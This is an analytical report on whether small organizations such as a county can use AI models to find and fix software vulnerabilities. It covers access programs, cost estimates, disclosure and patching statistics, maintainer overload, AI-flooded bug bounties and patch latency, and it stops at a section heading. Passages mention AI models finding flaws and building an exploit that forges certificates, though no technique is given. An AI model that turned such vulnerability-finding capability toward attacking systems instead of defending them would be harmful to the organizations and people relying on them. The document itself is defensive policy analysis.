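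State audits in Washington show how a flaw in purchased software can be fixed for many customers at once. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *SAO Cybersecurity FY2025 Special Report* (2025) describes audits of 39 local governments that run critical infrastructure. The audits were mainly penetration tests from outside the network, with short interviews about security practices. They found 264 vulnerabilities, 27 of them critical or high in severity and 204 low or informational. One recurring risk came from a technology vendor that served many water agencies in Washington and elsewhere, and the vendor made significant improvements. Federal agencies later gave the same advice, according to the office's *Improvements to critical infrastructure, other work highlighted in cybersecurity reports*.

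Unlike the county, the auditors could run penetration tests and show the vendor that the same problem kept turning up. A county with a single report from an AI model would probably have had a harder time getting the vendor's attention.

The county would probably benefit most from checking its configuration, meaning its firewall rules, user accounts and server settings. The employee can export these as text and ask the model what looks dangerous. It might flag a firewall rule, left from a contractor's visit three years ago, that still lets anyone on the internet try to log in to a server, or a retired clerk's account that still has administrator rights. Fixing either problem doesn't require a patch from a supplier.

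The model can check only the settings it receives, so it would miss a forgotten server in a library basement. The employee also has to judge the advice, because a bad firewall change could cut off the sheriff's office. Anthropic requires data retention for nearly everyone in the program to monitor for misuse. The employee would be sending the company a detailed description of the county's defenses, and should remove passwords and keys from the files first.

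Anthropic told StateScoop that one state's security team used the company's products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities in the state's systems within hours. The speed is encouraging, but the state had a security team to deal with the results, and a small organization may not.

### What it would cost

The table gives a rough estimate of where the county's effort would go. It assumes that the model costs $20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text AI companies usually charge by) and that the employee's time costs $50 an hour, including benefits. Every other number in the table is also an assumption or is calculated from one.

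| Task | Assumptions | Staff hours | Usage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Application, security keys and account setup | 8 | $0 |
| Owned code | 4 hours to collect 20,000 lines; 10 findings to check at 30 minutes each; 4 to fix at 3 hours each; 4 million tokens | 21 | $80 |
| Bought software | 12 hours to list 40 products and their versions; 10 outdated products at 2 hours each; 2 million tokens | 32 | $40 |
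| Configuration | 6 hours to export and clean the settings; 30 findings to check at 30 minutes each; 15 to fix at 2 hours each; 3 million tokens | 51 | $60 |
| Total | | 112 | $180 |

The staff time comes to $5,600, about 31 times the usage cost. Subscription fees and security keys would add a little. If the model used ten times as many tokens, the usage bill would be $1,800, about a third of the staff cost. A 50% discount like OpenAI's would save $90 on the original $180 bill, less than the cost of two hours of staff time.

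An employee who can spare four hours a week for security would need 28 weeks to finish. That estimate doesn't include time for the new flaws and updates that would keep arriving in the meantime.

The least certain assumption is that there would be 30 configuration findings. The Washington audits averaged about seven findings of all kinds per government, though testers working mainly from the outside will miss things that a full settings review would catch. With seven configuration findings, half of them needing a fix, the total drops to about 78 hours, which is still more than four months of work at four hours a week.

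### Is eligibility still the main obstacle?

In April the county couldn't apply for a Mythos model. Now an individual with a passport and a paid plan can apply without proving any expertise, and may get an answer in two days. The model can also make up for some missing skill, since it can explain a finding in plain language and write the patch. On this reading, the companies have largely opened access, and small organizations that want better tools can get them for a few hundred dollars.

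Permission may never have been what small organizations lacked most. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, writes in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the resources, expertise or incentives to use AI for defense. Anthropic has also acknowledged that these defenders are severely short of resources. Glasswing's partners had far more staff than the county does, yet Anthropic has written that although they found many vulnerabilities, this has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

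The second reading fits the county better. Getting access takes 8 of its 112 hours, so simplifying the application further would hardly help. Ten more hours a week from a part-time assistant would cut the work from 28 weeks to 8. The employee might also have better uses for the first few of those hours. In the small-business survey, 88.4% of firms had backups but only 61.4% had tested them. Testing a backup and requiring MFA on every important account don't require a restricted model. SecureWorld recommends that small teams enforce the protections they already have before they buy anything new.

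## Do the flaws found in widely used software get fixed?

The strongest argument for starting with large suppliers is that one upstream fix can protect everyone who uses the product. Brian Fox, co-founder of the software company Sonatype, made this argument in a statement published by the Linux Foundation (2026). Such a fix would greatly help the county with the land-records program. The county would only have to install an update it was going to receive anyway, without passing an identity check or finding 112 hours of staff time.

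Some of the flaws are in software that a county could easily be running. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists flaws in the web server nginx, the office suite LibreOffice, and the image processor ImageMagick. One of the ImageMagick flaws, rated high, came from a missing size check, much like the invented flaw in the county's scan-reading code. Another flaw, now patched, was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine to a visitor.

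The county can't receive such a fix until someone makes it, and most of the flaws found so far have no known patch.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. People, mostly at six outside security firms, then checked some of the results by reproducing each flaw and judging how serious it was. The table shows what happened to the flaws that the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's figures.

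| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| Reported to maintainers | 530, about 355 of them after assessment | about 32% |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of the 530 |

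The number reported includes 175 unchecked findings that the model had rated high or critical, which Anthropic sent to maintainers who had asked for them. Without these, there were about 355 reports from the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

False alarms explain little of the drop from 6,202 flaws to 75 patches. Nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, although the model often overrated their severity, and only 62.4% of those assessed turned out to be high or critical. The large drops come when people have to assess and patch the flaws. Nobody had yet assessed 72% of the flaws the model considered serious, and 86% of the reported ones had no known patch. The 75 patches amount to 1.2% of the 6,202 flaws, or about 2% of the nearly 3,900 that Anthropic expected to be confirmed as high or critical.

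Most of the other flaws were still in a queue, so the May count understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. Anthropic's policy generally gives maintainers 90 days, and many of those periods had just begun. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes and probably misses some. But the company also wrote that the low number reflected a real problem, because its reports were adding to the workload of people who already had too much to do.

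Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because the reported one probably covers only finished patches, and the program was so new that only quick patches could have been finished.

### What had changed by November

Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they need a different baseline from the 530 and 75 above. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the May totals for all severities. The May count of confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

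| Flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Patching sped up. The number of patches grew more than sixfold while the number of reports roughly tripled. But the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch also tripled.

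These totals also allow a rough test of whether maintainers just needed more time. By November 2, they had had at least 164 days to fix the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share must be lower, because some patches were surely for later reports. More time helped, but most early reports seem to have gone well past 90 days without a fix that Anthropic knows of.

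Anthropic's count of real flaws includes some that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach in normal use. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, so some of those are probably wrong. The 12% figure therefore understates the share of flaws worth fixing that have a fix, but these corrections seem unlikely to raise it above half.

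Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, so in most cases somebody knows about the flaw but has not finished dealing with it. Other flaws have not reached a maintainer. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their review. Someone had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

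The firms are also far behind in checking suspected flaws. Between May and November, they confirmed about 26 a day. At that pace, the rest would take about three years, even if the models found nothing new.

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's total of 629 patches, which depends on the company's tracking. Anthropic names a flaw publicly once the flaw's disclosure period ends. Before that, its public list shows a hash and a date and, once the maintainer has received the report, the flaw's status and severity ratings. In June the security company VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws on the list, although Anthropic had reported 88 security advisories. The list had not grown in nearly three weeks, and it left out the one CVE that Anthropic had already publicized. By November it included that CVE and dozens of others.

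In June, the head of Endor Labs, a software security company, said that fewer than 5% of thousands of confirmed open-source flaws had a patch. That is close to Anthropic's figure of 97 out of 1,726, and he may have been using the same numbers, so his statement adds little independent support.

A patch can also exist without being in the version that people use. Bressers (2026) discusses research into these "backport gaps" in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. They occur when developers fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version. Anthropic says its count covers released fixes, but the glossary in its *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has "landed". If "landed" includes changes made only to the main code, some of the 629 fixes may not have reached users yet.

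### Companies that repair their own code

Mozilla did much better with Firefox. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and can put a fix into the next release without waiting for someone outside the company to approve it.

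Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the businesses fixing their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use, so the result is better evidence about the effect of having programmers available than about the effect of restricted access.

Neither number shows what share of flaws these companies fixed. Mozilla's 271 counts only flaws that were fixed, and the 2,100 may include many minor problems. The share fixed is also unknown for the part of Glasswing that matters most to the upstream argument, the partners' work on their own software. In roughly the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in that software, but Anthropic did not publish how many were patched.

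Indirect evidence suggests that the partners were fixing many flaws. A Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, but the companies had good reason to fix products that carry their names.

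All this favors giving the model to large suppliers early, because they have the staff to fix the flaws it finds. But the county's land-records supplier may have no more spare time than the volunteer whose code it uses.

### The shortage of people to check and repair flaws

Open-source maintainers used to complain mainly about bad AI-generated vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because of them. The reports have since become much better. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). He said reports with a working exploit were especially useful because an engineer could confirm the flaw right away.

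But a good report takes more of a maintainer's time than a bad one, which can just be deleted. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches.

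Suppose the volunteer in the county example has five hours a week for his project, and each real flaw takes him ten hours to check, fix and release. He can deal with 26 a year. If a scan finds 60, he needs more than two years to fix them all. He could start with the most serious, but the ratings that come with the reports are often too high. The security firm Trail of Bits found that, without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical.

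He may also receive several reports of the same flaw. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, described the private security list for its core code as "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. Anthropic added to this problem. In November it lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of others it had found.

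Duplicate reports also suggest that flaws still waiting in the queue are at risk, because if several researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaw, a criminal with a comparable model has a good chance of finding it too.

The shortage extends beyond volunteers. Quincy Castro, security chief of Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix.

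Maintainers can reduce some of the load. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes removing duplicates as the easiest part, since even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones. Filtering out false alarms is harder, but it improved a lot when a project had written down what it considers an attack and how it rates severity. Projects without such a document would need someone to write it first.

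### More scanning, paid for with credits

In August, Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, a $35 million credit fund for patching flaws in widely used open-source projects, automating scans and repairs, and trying designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The company planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and had not named the recipients at launch.

Credits can help with repairs because the model can draft and test a patch, but they can't pay the volunteer to take a day off work to review it. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations, about a ninth of the value of the credits. The Linux Foundation also received $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to support open-source security, according to ITOps Times.

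OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on October 8, bypasses the queue at the outside firms by sending the model's reports directly to maintainers who join. Each report includes steps to reproduce the flaw and sometimes a suggested patch. Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

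Early results on accuracy are good. Professional testers examined 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known flaws, and one was wrong. The 12 duplicate or wrong reports, about one in eight, would have wasted a maintainer's time. Anthropic warns that reports can still overstate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

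The test measured whether the findings were correct, not whether anyone fixed them. OSS Scanner moves the work of checking from paid reviewers to maintainers, so a project that is already behind could fall further behind. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges this risk and says the service is for established projects that are important to infrastructure or users' security and can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects can pause the reports, and unchecked findings don't start a 90-day clock. The county's volunteer can apply, but he is a poor fit if only a few small suppliers use his code or if he is already behind.

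### Engineers who bring the patch

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June. Engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, review the findings before a maintainer sees them, and write patches. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the burden on maintainers (*Patch the Planet*, 2026). Each selected project gets six months of ChatGPT Pro and an engineer for a week.

In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers accepted 37. The best case was aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. By November, the running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covered 72 codebases:

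- The engineers had reported 2,055 issues.
- They had written patches for 679 of them, or 33%.
- Maintainers had accepted 472 of those patches, and the other 207 were still open.

Of the reported issues, 23% had an accepted fix, about twice the share on Anthropic's dashboard. The two programs aren't directly comparable, because Patch the Planet works with projects that asked for help. Some of its contributions are also tests and ordinary improvements, which are easier to accept than delicate security fixes. Maintainers had accepted 70% of the patches written for them, which is the more useful number. Most of the unfixed issues (1,376) had no patch yet.

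The 472 accepted patches, about 6.6 per codebase, allow a very rough estimate of how many engineers the backlog would need. If each codebase took one engineer one week, the 4,458 flaws without a known patch on Anthropic's dashboard would take about 680 weeks of work, or 14 engineers for a year. One week is almost certainly too low, because Trail of Bits put dozens of engineers on the first 19 projects. If the real effort is five times as great, the work would need about 70 engineers for a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost around $18 million, half the face value of Anthropic's credit fund.

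The harder flaws would take longer, and maintainers would still have to review every patch. Even so, a few large companies could probably afford to fix the shortage.

### Akrites and Gold Eagle

Some of those companies have started to pool engineers. In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It is meant to give maintainers a single point of contact that would collect reports, remove duplicates, help write patches and coordinate their publication. If a critical project has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as the maintainer of last resort.

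Each Akrites member has to lend between one and ten engineers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). With just over 20 founding members, that comes to about 20 to just over 200 people, which is in the right range for the estimate above if they work on it full time. After two months Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its technology chief, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. He expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September. Akrites had not yet reported how many flaws it had helped to fix.

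Some people in the field worried that it would duplicate existing arrangements. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one participant pointed out that Linux distributors already share a private list for coordinating fixes, and that a parallel process could split the community. Robinson's duplicates suggest that the existing arrangements weren't keeping up, but a second process helps only if researchers stop sending the same flaw to both.

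In July, the US government announced its own version, Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse that is supposed to help companies and agencies use AI to find, rank and patch flaws. The administration described it as already operating, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted on July 29 that there was still no guidance on how a company could take part or how the clearinghouse would decide what to fix first.

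Gold Eagle could help organizations with old systems. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that it could publicize user-written patches for versions a supplier no longer supports. The publication also reported doubts about putting the Treasury in charge of this work.

### Whether the fix goes into the free version

Akrites has promised to send its fixes back to each original project, where anyone can get them. Other efforts are initially more focused on paying customers. Red Hat says its Project Lightwell serves its enterprise customers. Athena, a coalition led by Chainguard, had developed more than 2,000 patches from 20,000 findings by late June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The coalition plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public.

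Preparing fixes early is sensible, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw. These companies also pay for much of the repair work, and Athena plans to send maintainers organized batches of reports so that they can patch the original code as well. But a bank that uses a hardened version could be safe from a flaw that remains in the volunteer's original code. The county's records supplier downloads that original code for free and can pass a fix on to the county only after the volunteer has reviewed the patch and published a new release.

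## Do bug bounties cover the software that small organizations depend on?

The AI companies' scanning programs concentrate on widely used code, so they are unlikely to reach land-records software with 60 customers. A bug bounty is another way to get outsiders to examine such software. Any supplier can offer one, and the reward might attract skilled researchers, along with whatever AI models they use.

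### How a bounty works and who pays

The supplier publishes rules on which systems researchers may test, which methods are off limits and how much it pays for each kind of flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw sends a report with steps to reproduce it. Someone then checks whether the flaw is real and new, and how serious it is. The supplier pays the first person to report it and repairs the software.

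The software's owner usually pays for a bug bounty, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that recruits researchers and handles their reports. According to its AWS Marketplace listing, HackerOne charges a fixed subscription plus a pool of rewards, with an extra fee if payouts exceed the pool. Governments also pay for bounties. The Pentagon, for example, has a program for researchers based in the United States. Companies and donors can also pool money for software whose owner can't pay, as the Internet Bug Bounty did for open-source code.

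A researcher's expected reward is the bounty times the chance that the report is valid, times the chance that nobody else reported the flaw first. Suppose a bounty pays $370, close to the median that Sridhar and Ng found in *Hacking for good* (2021). If a researcher spends ten hours on a report with a 50% chance of being valid, and a valid report has a 20% chance of being a duplicate, the expected reward is $148, or less than $15 an hour.

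The supplier has to check every report, including the bad ones. If each check takes 45 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, it costs $75. The supplier checks 2.5 reports for each new flaw, so each flaw costs about $188 in checking and $370 in reward.

Slow repairs make a bounty less attractive to researchers, because until a flaw is fixed, others can keep finding it and earn nothing. A supplier with two programmers may have this problem however much it pays.

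### Permission to test

Breaking into a live system without the owner's consent can be a crime, even if the researcher means well. A vulnerability disclosure policy, which doesn't have to offer money, reduces this risk by giving researchers an address for reports and a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. In a HackerOne survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of 1,698 leading researchers had withheld a flaw because the company had no such policy and they feared legal trouble. That fear is reasonable, though HackerOne has an interest in this finding because it sells services to companies that want reports.

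Researchers also need someone to report flaws to. In *The systems that no one will test*, Perone (2026) recalls finding a flaw in 2020 that exposed the personal records of any Brazilian. He had trouble finding the right official to phone, and the official who answered didn't believe him at first. The agency fixed the problem quickly once it understood. A small supplier could avoid most of this difficulty with a web page and an email address that somebody reads.

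The supplier of the county's land-records program can let researchers test its own copy, but only the county can let them attack the county's server.

### What studies of bounty markets found

Sridhar and Ng analyzed HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, and the data covered private programs that earlier researchers couldn't see.

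Simple comparisons between programs can mislead. For example, slow repairs may discourage researchers, but receiving many reports also slows repairs. The study therefore used repair times from three months earlier. It also used the number of recent public data breaches to predict how many companies would join HackerOne, since news of breaches might persuade a company to start a bounty.

A 10% higher reward was associated with only 1% to 2% more valid reports. The median program received four valid reports a month, and doubling its reward would bring in roughly one more every two months. Many researchers, especially new ones, seem to want experience and a reputation as much as money.

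Company size hardly mattered either. A company at the 75th percentile of revenue received 0.05 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th, or one extra report every 20 months. Sridhar and Ng concluded that bounties work for companies of all sizes.

That conclusion doesn't extend to the land-records supplier. Half of the companies in the study had revenue of at least $180 million, and all of them had already bought HackerOne's management service and offered cash. The study shows that the smaller companies among them did about as well as the larger ones, but not what would happen to a firm that has never been able to afford a program.

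The low estimate of how much researchers respond to money is also uncertain, because the study didn't measure how serious each flaw was. Serious flaws pay more but are harder to find, so Sridhar and Ng think this omission probably made researchers look less sensitive to money than they are.

Older bounty programs received fewer reports. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than those at the 25th, so a program brings in most of its reports early unless the supplier adds new code. Medical companies received 4.6 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the comparison group, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be zero. If the difference is real, it may be because criminals pay well for medical records, which makes reporting a flaw less attractive than selling it.

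Sridhar and Ng summarize an earlier analysis in which the average public bounty program cost $85,000 a year and yielded 156 distinct flaws, or about $545 per flaw. That cost excludes platform subscriptions and staff time. A supplier with 60 county customers would have to charge each about $1,400 a year to cover the $85,000 alone.

### Cheap reports, expensive checking

All these studies came before AI models could write a plausible vulnerability report in minutes. *Navigating the AI Wave*, by Lee, a HackerOne executive, describes report volumes across the industry more than doubling from February 2026. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

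The table extends the $370 example. A researcher using a model spends 20 minutes and $2 on each report, and duplicates become more common because other people run similar tools on the same code. The supplier still takes 45 minutes to check each report. All the inputs are assumptions, but the two rates of valid reports are close to cURL's in 2025 and in spring 2026.

| | By hand | AI, 5% valid | AI, 15% valid |
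|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's time per report | 10 hours | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance that a valid report is a duplicate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Expected reward per report | $148 | $11 | $33 |
| Researcher's return per hour, after model costs | $15 | $27 | $94 |
| Reports the supplier checks per new flaw | 2.5 | 33 | 11 |
| Supplier's cost per new flaw, including reward | $558 | $2,870 | $1,203 |

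In the middle column, 95% of the reports are wrong, but the researcher still earns more per hour than before. The supplier's cost per new flaw rises fivefold. Better models lower that cost, but they also make reporting more profitable, so the supplier should expect more reports.

According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the search software company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, and a senior engineer typically spends 30 to 60 minutes checking each one. Checking them all would take one person four to eight months of full-time work.

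Elastic now uses an AI system for the first check of each report, at about $2 per report. Its assessments matched those of human engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, but a system that rejected everything would also match them most of the time, because the engineers reject most reports. On a smaller sample used for tuning, engineers had accepted only 68% of the reports that the system would have accepted. An engineer still makes every final decision. Elastic also tuned the system on more than 3,300 of its own past reports, while the land-records supplier may have only a few.

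Ending a bug bounty doesn't necessarily stop the reports. Daniel Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of cURL's reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He ended the bounty and, after a month's break, accepted reports again without paying for them. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

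Together, those figures mean real flaws were arriving at least six times as fast, even though cURL had stopped paying for them. This fits the finding that many researchers don't work mainly for money. But the models also improved during those months, so nobody can tell how many reports cURL would have received if it had kept paying. It now gets more than one report a day, and in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg says he spends almost all his working time on them.

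### Which programs closed

Several large companies restricted their bounties in 2026. GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple capped the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). On October 1, Google stopped accepting most new reports in its open-source program, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google expects to give an update in early 2027 and has kept its other bounties open (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

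Smaller companies had fewer options. Computing reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April. Splunk reports that Superthread closed its program and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one. These few examples don't show how common such closures are. Still, Apple can limit its queue and pay people to work through it, while a small firm may have to shut its queue down.

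HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said the company's payouts to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). If report volume at least doubled over roughly the same period, the average payment per report fell by more than a third. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less, because companies can find them with automated tools.

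### A reporter, two free models and a WordPress plugin

Small organizations often build their websites with WordPress and add features through plugins, many of which come from small developers. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (November 2026), Otto described finding a flaw in a plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. Otto is a CyberScoop reporter who covers security but doesn't write code. Using two freely available AI models, he took six hours to choose a target, find the flaw, test it and submit a report. An outside organization confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

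He wanted to search software with enough users to matter but less scrutiny than something like Linux, and one of the models suggested WordPress plugins. Anyone following the same reasoning would choose similar targets, whether or not the developer pays bounties.

This is one success, and CyberScoop might not have published a story if Otto had spent six hours and found nothing. He also knew the field well enough to choose a sensible target and recognize a finding worth reporting. Still, he did not need a restricted model or much skill, and a criminal could have done the same.

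The plugin was unusually easy to test. Otto could download the code, run it on his own laptop without needing anyone's permission, and send his report to an organization that collects such reports. The county's land-records program has none of these advantages. An outsider can't download it, and the only running copies may hold real people's deeds.

The developer of such a program, however, can do what Otto did with even less trouble, because it has all the source code, needs no permission, and knows which behavior is intended. For routine flaws, a developer that spends an afternoon with a model will probably get better value than one that pays strangers to do the same and then checks their reports.

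Outsiders are more useful for finding flaws in how a business process works. Sprague's examples include a refund process that people can abuse and an approval step they can bypass. A similar flaw in a city's billing system might let a resident cancel someone else's water service. HackerOne profits if companies keep paying people to look for such flaws, but the distinction is plausible because a model reading the code may not know what the billing office meant to allow.

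### School records, municipal billing and clinical systems

An outsider often can't tell whether a supplier of specialized software runs a bounty. Sridhar and Ng report that 79% of HackerOne's programs were private, meaning only invited researchers could take part. A school-records company with no public bounty may have a private one, so a school district would have to ask. It could also ask whether the company has a disclosure policy and how quickly it answers reports, which matters more than the size of the reward.

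Clinical software is a partial exception. Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for new internet-connected medical devices to have a plan for coordinated disclosure. Much of the software hospitals use for records, scheduling and billing doesn't count as a medical device, so the requirement doesn't cover it.

It is just as hard to tell who belongs to the staged-access programs. None of the 24 publicly named participants mainly sells school-records, municipal or clinical software, though some of Glasswing's undisclosed members could well make clinical systems. A supplier with a few dozen county customers is less likely to be a member, but it can now apply for the Defense tier.

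### Do bounties favor suppliers that can pay?

The largest rewards come from rich companies. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*). OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum would fund the average public program in the earlier study for two years.

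The HackerOne data seem to contradict this, since neither the size of the reward nor the company's revenue made much difference to the number of valid reports. But the data cover only companies that already had a bounty program, so they leave out suppliers that can't afford the subscription, the rewards and an engineer to check reports. Money probably matters most in determining whether a supplier has a program at all.

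Low bounties may also affect who takes part. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that the best researchers respond more to money than beginners do. The top 7% of researchers produced nearly 40% of valid reports, so losing them would reduce the number of valid reports. AI may be widening this gap, as 68% of researchers in a 2026 HackerOne survey said it had led them to look for more complex flaws with higher rewards. A small supplier would then be left with beginners using AI, whose reports can be useful but take the most checking.

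The supplier can limit that work by inviting a few researchers instead of opening its program to everyone. Public programs attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. Inviting researchers also lets the supplier give them a test copy filled with invented records.

### Pooled and public bounties

If small suppliers can't pay for bug bounties, their customers could pay together. If 3,000 US counties each contributed $500 a year, the $1.5 million would cover about 17 programs at the average cost of $85,000, not counting subscriptions, checking and repairs. But each county would get the fixes whether or not it contributed, so many would be tempted not to pay. A state or federal agency would probably have to fund the pool.

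A reasonable objection is that public money would then reward suppliers for selling carelessly written software. The agency could answer it by requiring suppliers to commit to fixing confirmed flaws by a deadline, and by letting counties see which suppliers refused to take part.

The Internet Bug Bounty shows the risk of paying only for discovery. HackerOne paused submissions to it because AI had sped up reporting so much that recipients couldn't check and fix everything, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). A bounty pool for county software would probably reach that limit sooner, because the software's suppliers have fewer programmers. The pool would need to spend part of its money on engineers who check reports and help write patches. Google has suspended its open-source bounty and suggested that researchers turn to its Patch Rewards Program in the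 meantime.

Instead of bounties, a public program could fund penetration tests like those in the Washington State audits. It would lose the variety of a large crowd of researchers, but the supplier would get one carefully checked report instead of 33 that someone still has to read.

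## How quickly do small organizations install patches, and how much of their risk does that explain?

A patch protects the county only after somebody installs it. The land-records example assumed that this took 45 days. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that combines data from almost a hundred contributors, found a similar median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw that attackers were known to use. Other measurements range from 9 to 87 days, partly because researchers differ in how they treat unpatched machines.

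### Three measures and what distorts them

The median patch latency is the middle value when patching delays are put in order. The remediation rate is the share of flaws that organizations have fixed by a certain date. The exposure window is the time when attackers have a working exploit and the organization has not yet fixed the flaw.

Suppose ten counties receive the same patch on the same day, and criminals start using the flaw on day 10. Four counties install the patch, on days 5, 10, 20 and 30. The other six still haven't installed it on day 90, when a researcher collects the data. If she counts only the four counties that installed it, the median patch latency is 15 days and the average exposure window is 7.5 days. Across all ten counties, the median is more than 90 days, and the average exposure window is at least 51 days and still growing.

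The remediation rate is 40%, which is more informative because it counts the unpatched counties. But it depends on when the researcher measures it, since a patch released last week will seem neglected. It also leaves out machines nobody knows about, which are probably the least likely to be patched.

Looking only at flaws that are still open causes the opposite error. On day 91, every open case is more than 90 days old, because the four quicker counties have dropped out of the data. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86% to 97% of open critical and high flaws were more than 90 days old in data on 1,293 firms from the security company Detectify. These firms have a serious backlog, but this doesn't mean that nine in ten of their flaws take three months to fix.

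A survival curve avoids much of this trouble. It shows what share of flaws is still open on each day after a common starting point. The six slow counties stay in the data, and nobody has to guess when they will finish.

### 9, 43 or 87 days

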